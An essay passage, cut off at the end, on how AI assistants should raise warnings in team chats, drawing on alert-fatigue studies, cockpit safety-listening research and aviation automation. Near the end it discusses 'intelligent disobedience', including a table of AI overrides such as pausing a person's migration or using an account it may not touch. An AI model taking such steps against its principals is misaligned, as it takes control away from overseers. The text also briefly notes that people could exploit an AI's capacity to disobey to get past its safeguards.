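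Doctors who prescribe by computer get warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. An override can be right, since many alerts are trivial and the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years. But doctors who get used to dismissing pointless alerts can easily dismiss an important one.

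More alerts also seem to make each one less effective. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that, among 112 primary care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same visit. At that rate, three extra reminders would cut it to about a third of its original level. These figures are all several years old, and the alerts came from fixed rules. An AI that understands the situation might do better, but it would still have to be right often enough for people to keep reading its alerts.

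If people act on warnings about as often as past warnings have proved correct, an assistant that raises fewer false alarms can get more errors fixed. For the 200 statements, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means that people act on 15 per cent of the 1.8 true warnings and correct about 0.3 errors. With the 0.5 per cent rate, they act on 65 per cent and correct about 1.2, four times as many, although the assistant detects the same errors in both cases.

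Something similar may happen to people. Newton distinguishes employees who keep raising one problem from "patrollers", who raise many different ones. He argues that colleagues are likely to ignore patrollers, even though employees who bring many new ideas tend to get those ideas accepted. He also cites a long-term care unit manager who was about to leave her best-paid job ever because of constant complaints, few of which she thought valid.

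An AI that monitors everything is a patroller by design. The woman in Newton's example had to resign to get away from her patroller, but a team can mute an AI. The team will then also miss the AI's warning about the failed backup.

So the assistant should assume that each unnecessary message makes the team less likely to heed later warnings. In the rule, c should therefore be larger than the fifteen minutes of reading time, by an amount that depends on the team's recent experience. After a week of false alarms, the assistant should need more confidence before it mentions a slow query, but not before it mentions something that could destroy the customer records, because failing to warn the team about that would do far more harm than wasting fifteen minutes.

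### Unrequested help from an AI and from a colleague

An interjection can also lower the self-respect of the person it addresses. Harari and Amir tested this in two experiments with full-time workers in the United States (*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, 2025).

In the first, 761 participants imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some asked for help, and others received an offer they hadn't requested. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, and the wording was otherwise parallel. The unrequested offer was a pop-up message that said "Hey, let me help you with this" and offered ideas in return for the data. Participants then rated how much the helper threatened their sense of competence, with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and how willing they would be to accept the help.

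| Helper | Threat to self | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| AI, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Colleague, not asked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| AI, not asked | 2.70 | 4.91 |

People found help more threatening when they hadn't asked for it, whether it came from an AI or a colleague. Without a request, the two did not differ significantly in how threatening their help was. When people had asked, the AI's help was more threatening than the colleague's, because asking made a colleague's help much less threatening but an AI's only slightly less so. Harari and Amir suggest that the usual give and take between colleagues makes needing help less uncomfortable, and that people don't have this relationship with software.

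The second experiment, with 571 participants, tested whether asking permission makes unrequested help less threatening. An imaginary assistant for PowerPoint either offered its help and asked "Would you like me to proceed?" or went ahead and attached a draft. Participants found both more threatening than help they had requested, with scores of 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft, against 2.47 for requested help. The difference between the offer and the draft was not significant, so asking permission did not measurably soften the intrusion. An assistant that opens with "Can I make a suggestion?" may therefore annoy the lead before she reads the suggestion.

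Participants only imagined these situations, and people who say they would refuse help may accept it when a deadline is close. People also judge themselves by work like presentations, which may have made the offers more threatening. The offers vaguely promised ideas and did not mention a hazard, so the experiments are better evidence about suggestions than about warnings. They support holding minor suggestions until someone asks. It is unclear whether "last night's backup failed" would feel as threatening. That warning does not reflect on the lead's ability, but her colleagues would see it, whereas the participants imagined a private message.

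Under the rule, even a generous allowance for hurt feelings would not outweigh 3.8 hours. It could change the result for the rehearsal, where an hour of extra work already uses up part of the benefit. Hurt feelings therefore matter most for messages of middling value, and the team can decide for itself how to handle those. Harari and Amir propose letting users choose how much initiative an assistant may take, and letting them postpone or mute its suggestions. An engineering team could allow this for all messages except warnings about a short list of serious hazards, which nobody could mute.

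Its instructions to the assistant might then read: "Tell us at once about anything that could lose customer data or that we couldn't undo, and about any safer alternative. Check what you've found against a log or file first. Put everything else in a list that we can open when we want." The slow query and the shorter column name would go in the list, and the table count could be left out.

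## Whether people listen to a challenge from an AI

Even if the assistant reports the failed backup plainly and in good time, the lead can still reply "we'll be fine" and carry on. Researchers use the term "safety listening" for how people respond to a warning, whether they engage with the concern, ignore it or dismiss it. Judging whether people listen less well to an AI than to a colleague requires knowing how well colleagues listen to each other, and cockpit recordings offer some of the best evidence on that.

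### What crews said and heard before 172 accidents

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, studied transcripts of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, which involved airlines from 42 countries and killed about 11,000 people. Research assistants read 14,128 turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers and marked every turn in which the speaker raised a possible danger or expressed concern, not counting checklist readings. They scored the response to each marked turn based on the next three turns.

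| Score | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Immediate action | Near Portland, the first officer of United 173 says they can't reach any airport, and the captain orders a mayday call. |
| 1 | Spoken agreement | The first officer of Tower Air 41 doubts that the captain will get much of an engine run-up before take-off. The captain agrees and says they'll do their best. |
| 0 | No response | The flight engineer of Kalitta 808 warns twice about low airspeed while the crew looks for a strobe light on the ground. |
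| −1 | Disagreement | The first officer of Surinam 764 says the aircraft looks high for the runway, and the captain says it's okay now. |

Crews spoke up in all but two of the accidents. A bomb destroyed one of those two flights, Air India Flight 182, so its crew may have had nothing to notice. On average, crew members raised a danger in about one speaking turn in seven.

Colleagues usually responded well, with an average score of 0.89, a little below the score for spoken agreement. The crew listened well throughout in 82 accidents, nearly half of the total, and repeatedly ignored or dismissed concerns in 33. Poor listening therefore played a part in some accidents but not in others. Where crews did listen, some warnings came too late, like the one near Portland, and others concerned a fault that nobody on board could fix. On SAS 751, for example, the crew understood the first officer's repeated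 warnings, but the engines had already taken in ice.

The scale is also generous, because it counts spoken agreement as good listening even if nobody acts on it. When the co-pilot of a US Air Force flight remarked on the number of birds, the captain repeated the remark. The crew did not react in time, and 24 people died.

Captains got better responses than their juniors did. Crews that listened poorly pointed out fewer dangers, which fits the idea that a rebuff discourages the next warning. But the link explained only about 4 per cent of the variation between transcripts, and both scores cover a whole transcript, so they can't show which came first. The researchers also used only two of the transcripts to check how well their assistants agreed on what counted as a warning.

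### Rank, culture and training

Power distance is how far a culture accepts unequal authority. Noort and colleagues gave each airline its home country's score on the power distance index created by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Scores in their sample ranged from 11 to 104. When the score was 50 points higher, the odds that a junior crew member raised a danger were about a third lower, while captains raised dangers more often. The score made almost no difference to how well colleagues listened to a junior who spoke up. Deference therefore seems to affect mainly whether juniors speak, rather than whether others listen. A national score is only a rough guide to a particular cockpit, though, since people within a country differ and many crews include foreigners.

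The researchers also compared accidents before and after 1981, when airlines began introducing crew resource management training. Crews responded better to warnings after that date, but only at airlines from countries with low power distance. This fits an earlier report by Helmreich and colleagues that American courses worked poorly where people consider it disrespectful to question a superior.

Crews also spoke up about fewer dangers after 1981, again mainly where power distance was low. Noort and colleagues had expected the opposite. One possible reason is that first officers don't need to repeat a warning if the captain acts on it the first time. Another is that well-trained crews avoided accidents and so didn't appear in the sample. Airlines adopted the training at different times, and cockpits changed in other ways over the same decades, so the dates alone can't show that training caused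 either change.

### Successful warnings leave no accident

All 172 flights ended in an accident, so the transcripts can't show how often a warning prevents one. Suppose that 1,000 crews meet a serious danger and 990 of them speak up. If speaking up prevents an accident nine times in ten, 99 of those crews still crash. If all ten silent crews crash too, 91 per cent of the accidents will include a warning, even though warnings saved 891 flights. To measure the benefit, researchers would need recordings of close calls, which airlines guard carefully.

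The near-universal warnings can also be consistent with the NTSB's 1994 study, which found unchallenged errors in most of its accidents, and with the surveys in which airline crews admitted to frequent silence. These studies counted different things. Noort and colleagues counted a crew as having spoken up if anyone made one remark about one danger, even if it was only a hint or came from the captain. By that definition, even the Portland crew spoke up, because it hinted about fuel. The NTSB looked for specific errors that a colleague should have corrected, and the surveys asked people about concerns they had kept to themselves. A crew can talk about bad weather throughout an approach without anyone telling the captain to abandon it.

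People often agree with a colleague's warning but don't act on it, and they listen less to someone of lower rank. A fair standard for how well people listen to an AI is therefore not very high.

### A human expert in disguise

If people treat a machine differently, the cause might be the quality of its contributions or the belief that it is a machine. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of that belief. In virtual reality, three teammates steered a spacecraft back to Earth through a series of rings. Each controlled one kind of movement and saw only part of the surroundings. Ten teams consisted of three people. The other twelve paired two people with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI that could understand and talk to them. In fact, a human expert at the task controlled Alice.

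The teams with Alice passed through significantly fewer rings than the human teams, even though they had an expert. They did about as well when the rings were large, but fell behind when the rings were smaller and the task needed closer coordination. The people working with Alice spoke less and moved their own controls more often than their counterparts in the human teams, although Alice moved hers about as often as a human in the same seat. Qin and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to make up for faults they expected in the AI.

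Over three sessions, participants came to rate Alice as a better leader and as more helpful and trustworthy, but their teams still lagged behind. So a team may say it likes its assistant and still not work well with it.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the belief from the effect of Alice's behaviour. The researchers ran the two kinds of team one after the other with different people, and they trained Alice's operator to act consistently, which may have made her less adaptable than an ordinary teammate. The gap was just as clear in trials where nobody could speak, so people ignoring what Alice told them can't be the only cause. Qin and colleagues did not test warnings, but their results suggest that a competent AI teammate can still make a team worse at coordinating.

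### Facts that only the machine has

The assistant in the migration case knows something nobody else in the chat has mentioned. Psychologists study situations like this with a hidden profile, a task in which team members hold different facts and can find the right answer only by pooling them. Teams usually fail because they spend their time on the facts everyone already knows.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave such a task to 81 teams of German-speaking students. Each team had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, using a list of their good and bad points. The researchers distributed the points so that the best candidate, Gamma, looked worse than the other three to each member.

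| | What each person saw | What the whole team knew |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |
| Each rival | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

Some teams had an AI member called Alex, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In one version, Alex had every fact and recommended Gamma. In the other, Alex replaced one of the three people and had only that person's share of the facts. It recommended one of Gamma's rivals, as a person with those facts would. The researchers did not tell the teams how many of the facts Alex had.

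| Team | Number of teams | Chose Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25 | 28% |
| Three people and an AI with every fact | 28 | 68% |
| Two people and an AI with the third person's facts | 28 | 29% |

A team choosing at random would pick Gamma 25 per cent of the time, so only the AI with every fact helped. About four in five teams with that AI accepted its recommendation, often giving up the candidates they had preferred before the discussion.

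The teams whose AI had only a share of the facts questioned it and asked it to repeat its information more often than the other teams did, and they discussed the facts that only it held more than twice as intensely. Yet these facts rarely changed their minds. Eight of the teams chose Gamma, and in each of them someone had preferred Gamma from the start.

Zercher and colleagues think this happened because people trust a fact more when someone else in the group can confirm it. When Alex had every fact, a human member also knew each one and could vouch for it, but nobody could vouch for facts that only Alex had. In the video recordings, people were often more surprised by these facts than by a human colleague's. Participants also trusted this version of Alex less, rating it 3.21 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the version that had every fact.

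But the all-human teams did no better. A person who held the same facts failed to get them across about as often as Alex did, so people may neglect an unconfirmed fact whoever reports it. The teams were also right to doubt Alex's recommendation, which was wrong, but they mistakenly rejected its facts as well. Alex was a much weaker model than those on sale in late 2026, and it spoke only when a team asked it something, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to an uninvited warning.

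The assistant's report that the backup failed is also unconfirmed. If the assistant links to the log entry, Sam can open it and write "yes, it failed", which gives the lead a colleague's word as well as the assistant's. The assistant should also state what it has seen separately from what it recommends. The lead may have a good reason to reject the advice to postpone, but the backup would still be missing.

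### Machines that argue

A group can also use an AI as a devil's advocate, to argue against the prevailing view. A person in that role may make enemies and often argues without conviction. An AI has no friendships to lose, but the group may find it easier to ignore than a person.

*Voice for the Voiceless*, an anonymous manuscript, reports an experiment with 96 Korean adults in 24 chat groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could award the junior a bonus. The researchers steered the seniors towards safe choices and the junior towards ambitious ones. The groups then decided whom to promote to team leader and which company to sign a contract with. Each group held one discussion without an AI and one in which an AI based on GPT-4o posted an argument against the majority's view about every eight messages. In some groups, the junior could also send the AI private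 messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion.

The groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80 per cent of the time. In interviews, some seniors said they had discounted the AI because it was an AI. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

When the AI relayed juniors' views, they rated their psychological safety at 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 without the AI. Anonymity was meant to protect them, but they watched the seniors pass over their arguments and had to write to the AI while keeping up with the discussion. One thought the AI counted as about half a person. When the AI came up with its own counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied with the decision, rating it 5.08 compared with 3.83 without the AI. Some said they no longer felt like the only one who disagreed.

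The seniors' indifference does not show that they listened badly. The tasks had no right answer, the seniors had three votes out of four, and the AI objected on schedule whether or not it had a good point. Teams likewise learn to ignore an assistant that raises many false alarms. The experiment also included only 24 juniors and did not test how a group responds when the AI reports a fact anyone can check, such as a failed backup.

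People seem more willing to reconsider when the objection concerns their own work and they have set time aside for it. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, some students reviewed their work alone, some followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between users, and some faced an AI that objected on behalf of residents, city staff and others. The AI had followed their notes and spoken thoughts, so its objections were specific. It posted four objections, let the student mark the useful ones, and then posted four more.

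Students who worked with the AI reported reconsidering more and made more improvements than those who reflected alone. The written steps also prompted more reconsideration, so some of the benefit came from the method rather than from having an opponent. However, students with the AI generated and discarded more ideas than those with the written steps. The students judged their own reconsideration, and making more changes does not necessarily lead to a better design. They also had no audience that might embarrass them and no colleagues who could outvote the AI.

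Groups may also listen under the right conditions. Han and Martelaro describe an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate led groups to examine information about risks more carefully and could improve their decisions. The lead may take an objection better in a planning meeting that she opened by asking for problems than in a reply under her announcement.

### Citing a machine

A machine might also help people to speak up by giving them something to point to. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 45 teams of four intensive care doctors and nurses in a simulated hospital room. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with a life-threatening condition, such as septic shock. One of the devices was a ventilator that adjusts a patient's breathing automatically, using continuous measurements. The researchers treated it as an AI teammate, and every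 participant had used this kind of ventilator for at least six months.

Observers coded 9,850 events from the recordings. They noted when someone took information from the ventilator or from a colleague, and when someone spoke up, which meant using that information to contradict what the team was saying or doing. Two intensive care specialists scored the teams' treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams into a better and a weaker half.

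They then compared how often speaking up came directly after each kind of consultation with how often it would if the events came in random order. The resulting z-value is positive if the sequence is more common than expected and negative if it is rarer. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant.

| The team had just consulted | Better teams | Weaker teams |
|---|---|---|
| The ventilator | 5.09 | 0.87 |
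| A colleague | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, someone often spoke up right after consulting the ventilator. In the weaker teams, this happened no more often than chance would predict. The better teams did not speak up or consult the ventilator more often overall. After consulting a colleague, people in both groups were less likely than expected to speak up, though the result for the weaker teams fell just short of statistical significance.

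Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to voice a doubt when it rests on a machine's information, perhaps because colleagues are less likely to blame them personally. Since they only observed the teams, other explanations are possible. A doctor who already suspects a mistake may check the ventilator for evidence before saying so, and good doctors may do this more. Colleagues normally answer a question, so the next event after one is unlikely to be an objection. A z-value also grows with the number of events, so z-values of 5.09 and 0.87 do not mean that the ventilator had six times the influence. The ventilator also never raised an objection itself, so someone had to look at it and decide to speak.

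The ventilator seemed to help intensive care staff get a point across, but the AI did not seem to do the same for the Korean juniors. One possible reason is that the staff spoke for themselves and cited measurements that their colleagues could look at, while the juniors gave their opinions to the AI and the group heard only an opinion from a machine. If so, an assistant would help a hesitant engineer more by supplying evidence than by speaking for him. Sam might find it hard to tell the lead that her plan is careless, and much easier to write, "The log shows that last night's backup failed, so I think we should wait."

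Bienefeld and colleagues warn that people who hide behind the technology may stop trying to overcome their fear of speaking up, and that their own valid doubts may go unheard. Sam may have a bad feeling about the migration that no log supports, and the lead should hear about that too.

### Checking, ignoring and obeying

Groups also tend to rely too much on an AI's recommendations, according to research cited in *Voice for the Voiceless*. In the pilot selection task, about 41 per cent of the teams whose AI had only some of the facts chose the candidate it recommended, which was always a wrong one. That figure probably overstates how often teams gave in to the AI. The AI had the same misleading selection of facts as the people did, so many of them would have preferred a rival to Gamma anyway, and the researchers couldn't tell which teams had given in and which already agreed with the AI.

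Advising people to trust the assistant more would lead them to ignore fewer correct warnings but act on more wrong ones, and advising them to trust it less would do the opposite. Suppose an assistant gives 100 warnings, 65 of them correct, and someone can check each one in five minutes.

| What the team does with every warning | Real problems missed | Needless changes of plan | Time spent checking |
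|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 65 | 0 | None |
| Obeys it | 0 | 35 | None |
| Checks it | 0 | 0 | About 8 hours |

The table assumes that checks never go wrong, and some will. Still, eight hours is little time to spend if some of the 65 real problems would have lost customer records. Good safety listening means engaging with the concern, which can include finding that it is unfounded. The lead has listened well if she opens the log, sees that a second backup succeeded at four in the morning and says so.

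Some warnings leave no time for this. Noort and colleagues describe a landing by Aeroflot 9981 in which the co-pilot asked to go around, that is, to climb away and try again. The captain asked why, and by the time he agreed it was too late. Asking why is a good response to a warning in an office, but on a runway approach it is better to climb first and ask afterwards, because going around is usually safe and a bad landing may not be. A lead who gets a warning just before the migration can likewise postpone it first and read the log afterwards.

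### Who trains the listeners

Airlines and hospitals teach senior staff to acknowledge challenges from junior colleagues. An engineering team that adds an AI assistant to its chat usually gets instructions on how to ask it questions, which do little to help a lead respond when the assistant challenges her.

Noort and colleagues recommend that crew resource management training include listening, and Bienefeld and colleagues want health care staff to learn how to work with AI agents. Zercher and colleagues argue that managers should understand what information their AI has and make it easy to verify. It is less clear who should turn this advice into training for a software team. The vendor knows most about how its model fails, but it profits when customers trust the product. The employer is a better choice, since it bears the loss when the team ignores a true warning or is delayed by a false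 one. It can also require its leads to respond to a warning about lost data, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

The simplest habit to teach is replying with who will check the concern and by when, such as "Seen. Sam is looking at the backup log and will report by three." A thumbs-up or "good point" would count as agreement on the scale that Noort and colleagues used, but neither assigns anyone to check the log.

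The team could then practise on an invented migration. The assistant would raise six concerns, two of them false, and an observer would score the replies. The cockpit scale needs changing because it scores immediate action highest and disagreement lowest. A lead who cancelled the migration because of a false alarm would score higher than one who looked at the evidence and explained why the alarm was wrong. A better scale would give no points for silence, one for an acknowledgement, and two for checking the evidence and reporting the result, whatever the decision. In a chat, the next three messages may come within seconds or not until the next day, so the observer should count replies for as long as the warning is still useful.

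The exercise should include false warnings, because a team that practises only with true ones will learn to obey. Participants also should not know which concerns come from the assistant and which come from a colleague who has agreed to play along. If they check the colleague's concerns but skip the assistant's, the team has found a bias that might not show up in an interview, since few participants will say they ignored the assistant because it was an AI.

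How the lead replies to the assistant may also affect the people who read the chat. The Korean juniors lost confidence after the seniors ignored opinions that had secretly come from the juniors. The experiment did not test whether people also become more hesitant after seeing a leader dismiss a machine's own warning. But a junior engineer who reads "not now, bot" under a correct report of a failed backup sees how the lead takes bad news, and he may remember it the next time he finds a problem himself.

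## What to do when a warning is ignored

Suppose the assistant has reported the failed backup clearly and in good time, and the lead either hasn't replied or has written "we'll be fine". The assistant can repeat the warning, but at some point another message won't help. Airlines and hospitals have rules for that point that let a junior colleague do more than talk, though usually much less than take over the job.

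### After the second challenge

On an airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors, whatever their ranks. The FAA (2022) advises airlines to train the monitoring pilot to intervene in stages: report the deviation, suggest a correction and, if necessary, take the controls. In its example, the monitoring pilot calls "One dot high", meaning the aircraft is a little above its descent path. If the flying pilot answers "correcting" and does so, the monitoring pilot doesn't intervene further. If the flying pilot doesn't respond to two challenges in a row, the monitoring pilot announces "I have control, going around" and abandons the landing.

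An older version of the rule was United Airlines' "two-communication" rule, which most crews had adopted by 1988 (Flight Safety Foundation, 1988). Crew members had to suspect that a colleague was partly incapacitated if he did not respond appropriately to two remarks, or did not answer one about a serious departure from normal flight. A partly incapacitated person can look well but think poorly. Most flight managers added that the other pilot should take command if the flight was about to become unsafe.

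A captain who answers "no, continue" has heard the warning and made a decision. The FAA's guidance also allows a takeover when the flying pilot responds but does not correct the problem in time, though this is harder to carry out because the pilots disagree. The FAA warns of accidents and incidents in which both pilots ended up flying and neither monitored. The pilot who takes over has had time to decide, while the other may be startled and not yet understand why. The FAA therefore recommends a spoken exchange whenever control passes from one pilot to the other, so that both know who is flying.

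A nurse can't take the scalpel from a surgeon. If the surgeon ignores two challenges, AHRQ tells the nurse to go to a supervisor, and further up the chain of command if necessary, and to let the whole medical team know that she has asked for outside input. Anyone, however junior, may also "stop the line" and halt the work over a serious safety breach.

One of AHRQ's practice cases involves no danger to life. An aide called Judy sees a colleague, Matt, serving an ordinary dinner to a patient who has just had a tooth out. The patient's menu card says "regular diet", but the nurse has told Judy that the patient needs soft food. She tells Matt twice, and he takes the tray back to ask his supervisor. They didn't have to settle the disagreement themselves, because a late dinner does little harm.

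The pilot, the nurse and the aide all have the authority to return things to a safe state, but not to do the job their own way. The monitoring pilot takes the controls to climb away, and the two pilots can discuss the landing afterwards.

### One question at Lubbock, two calls at Roanoke

Early on 27 January 2009, an Empire Airlines cargo flight approached Lubbock, Texas, in freezing drizzle, with the first officer flying. The wing flaps extended unevenly. Both pilots had learned to abandon an approach if that happened, but the captain began troubleshooting the flaps without explaining his plan. The aircraft slowed until the stall warning went off. The first officer asked, "Should I go around?" The captain said no, and she did not ask again.

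The captain took the controls at about 700 feet and continued the approach. At about 500 feet, an automatic "pull up" warning sounded. The aircraft was descending at 2,050 feet a minute and would reach the ground in about 15 seconds at that rate. The captain applied full power 17 seconds after the warning. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, injuring both pilots, the captain seriously.

According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), she said she had wanted to abandon the landing but phrased it as a question to avoid offending the captain. When he refused, she trusted that he had a good reason. She remained concerned and later felt she should have called for it again, but did not know why she hadn't. He had 13,935 flight hours and she had 2,109, and the Flight Safety Foundation adds that colleagues called him a "guru".

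She did not need a takeover rule, because she was the pilot flying when she asked, and the airline's handbook told the pilot flying to call "go around" and begin the climb. The captain made the only takeover on that flight, and he used it to continue an approach that both of them should have abandoned.

In September 2025, the first officer on a CommuteAir flight to Roanoke, Virginia, was monitoring while the captain landed in heavy rain. The first officer called for a go-around as the jet crossed the start of the runway and again when it was more than halfway along. According to AVweb's report on the NTSB's preliminary findings, the captain landed anyway. The jet ran off the end into a bed of material that stops aircraft, and nobody on board was hurt. The preliminary findings do not settle whether the first officer should have taken over. By the second call there was little runway left, and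 a struggle over the controls might have been worse than the overrun.

A former regional airline pilot commented under the article that his company had avoided the problem by requiring the crew to go around if either pilot called for it. They could argue about it after landing. Under such a rule, the junior pilot can stop a landing without taking the controls.

### When a takeover is justified

Human teams allow a takeover only under fairly strict conditions. There must be no time to consult anyone else, and the danger must be clear enough for the airline to describe beforehand. The person taking over must be qualified to do the job, which is why a first officer may take the controls but a nurse may not take over an operation. That person must also account for the decision afterwards, to the airline and possibly to investigators. In return, the NTSB has asked airlines to promise pilots no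 reprisals for appropriate questioning.

A team has to write these conditions down before anyone uses them. In the FAA's *Recommendation 15-10* (2015), an industry committee advising the agency wrote that an airline should set its policy on intervention before it trains anyone to intervene. The committee also thought that judgement, such as deciding how bad the situation is and how long to wait, is harder to train than communication.

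The assistant in the migration case meets few of these conditions. It has eight hours rather than fifteen seconds. The backup is missing, but that does not mean the migration will fail. The assistant may know every command, but the lead knows things about the company that are not in the chat. The assistant has no licence to lose, and if it wrongly stopped the migration, people would have to answer for the mistake.

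### Aircraft systems that intervene

Some machines intervene without anyone's permission, or give orders that people must obey. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks signals from nearby aircraft. If two aircraft come dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves.

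On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they started down. TCAS then told them to climb and told the 757's crew to descend. The 757's crew followed the instruction immediately, but the Tupolev kept descending and the aircraft collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

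A BFU appendix records the Tupolev crew's words in the last minute. One man said, "It says 'climb'." Another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and somebody asked, "Descend?" The challenge was a remark and a question, and the crew kept descending. Learmount, an aviation journalist, writes that the controller repeated his instruction to descend seven seconds after the order to climb, which may have confirmed the crew's decision. The crew also disregarded a later instruction to climb faster.

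The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet because the 757's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who had told them to descend to 35,000 feet. If both crews had followed only the controller, the 757 would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed 1,000 feet below it. The BFU concluded that they would also have missed each other if both had followed TCAS.

The rules at the time did not make clear whether crews should obey TCAS or the controller. According to MiGFlug's article *Überlingen*, a guide for pilots called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could take to mean that the controller came first. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization gave the TCAS instruction precedence. A software team could have a smaller version of this conflict. If Sam starts a new backup at the assistant's request while the lead starts the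 migration because nobody has told her to wait, the backup will copy a database that is still changing.

TCAS can't help a pilot who has lost consciousness, as fighter pilots sometimes do in tight turns. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with an automatic ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment, so it seldom interferes with deliberate low flying. On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student passed out and his jet dived. His instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly shouted at him to recover, and Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive.

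Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like older 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the air. The original version relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 20 degrees, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed. A second MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

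| | TCAS | Auto GCAS | MCAS, original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Avoid another aircraft | Avoid the ground | Correct the handling at steep angles |
| Information | Signals from the other aircraft | Position, motion and a terrain map | One angle sensor |
| Action | An instruction to climb or descend | One pull-up | Nose-down push of up to about ten seconds, repeated |
| How a pilot overrides it | By flying differently, though the rules forbid it | With the controls | With trim switches, but only for a few seconds, or by cutting power to the trim motors |

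MCAS had a narrow purpose too, and each push was brief, so those features alone don't make a system safe. It failed because it relied on unreliable information and acted again after a pilot had countered it. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know what was pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand, which shows that an override has to work in the conditions in which people will need it.

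Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once for each event, and never harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. An AI assistant needs the same restriction. If the lead releases a hold on her migration, the assistant must accept her decision and not impose the hold again.

An AI assistant in a chat differs from all three systems in scope. Nobody can list in advance every hazard it might act on, and it works from messages and logs that may be incomplete. TCAS recognises one kind of emergency, and the BFU, as quoted by FlightGlobal, described it as a last line of defence whose instruction must be followed.

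### Intelligent disobedience

Some researchers nevertheless want AI to do more than advise. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that a strictly obedient teammate can contribute only what its instructions allow. Mirsky's model is the guide dog. Trainers teach these dogs to refuse a command to cross the road when a car is coming, and a blind person would be worse off with a more obedient dog.

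Mirsky builds on earlier work on robots that reject a command and explain why, but she also wants an AI to examine the plan behind the command. She and Peter Stone break the process into five steps. The AI keeps track of a standing goal, works out what the person wants now, infers how the person plans to get it, checks that plan against both goals, and mediates if there is a conflict. In the migration case, the standing goal is to protect the customers' records and the immediate goal is to move the database tonight, but the plan relies on a backup that doesn't exist. Mediation can mean proposing another plan, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the command.

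She also sorts AI systems by how much they do on their own, from level 0 to level 5, and gives an example of disobedience at each level. The last column of the table adds equivalent examples invented for the migration.

| Level | What the system normally does | Mirsky's example of disobedience | In the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | A robot arm repeats fixed movements | None, though a faulty motor may look like it | None |
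| 1, support | A grammar checker suggests corrections | It corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion | Posts a warning that nobody asked for |
| 2, occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleans but needs help with new obstacles | It refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path | Refuses to run the migration script |
| 3, limited autonomy | A surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if something unexpected happens | It pauses a surgeon's own stitching when it detects bleeding | Pauses a migration that the lead is running |
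| 4, full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot works alone inside a fence | It enters a restricted zone in an emergency | Uses an account it may not touch to make a backup |
| 5, full autonomy | A digital agronomist runs a farm | It switches the farm to a crop outside its mission | Abandons the database for a different product |

The levels measure how independent the system is, not how serious its disobedience is. The vacuum at level 2 stops, which harms nobody. The grammar checker at level 1 changes a legal document after its user has said no, and a lawyer who had kept the odd wording on purpose might not notice the change until the other side did. For a team, the important distinction is whether a system withholds its own work or alters somebody else's.

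Mirsky would begin with fully cooperative settings, where the AI and the people share the same goals, with clearly defined boundaries and human designers keeping ultimate control over when the AI may act. She notes that level 3 disobedience exists mainly in navigation, where the goal and the rules are clear and the sensors give immediate feedback. Surgery, teaching and mental health care lack these conditions. People may still lose trust in the AI after a correct override that contradicts their intuition. Someone could also exploit an AI's ability to disobey to persuade it to ignore its own safeguards.

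### The price of a mistaken override

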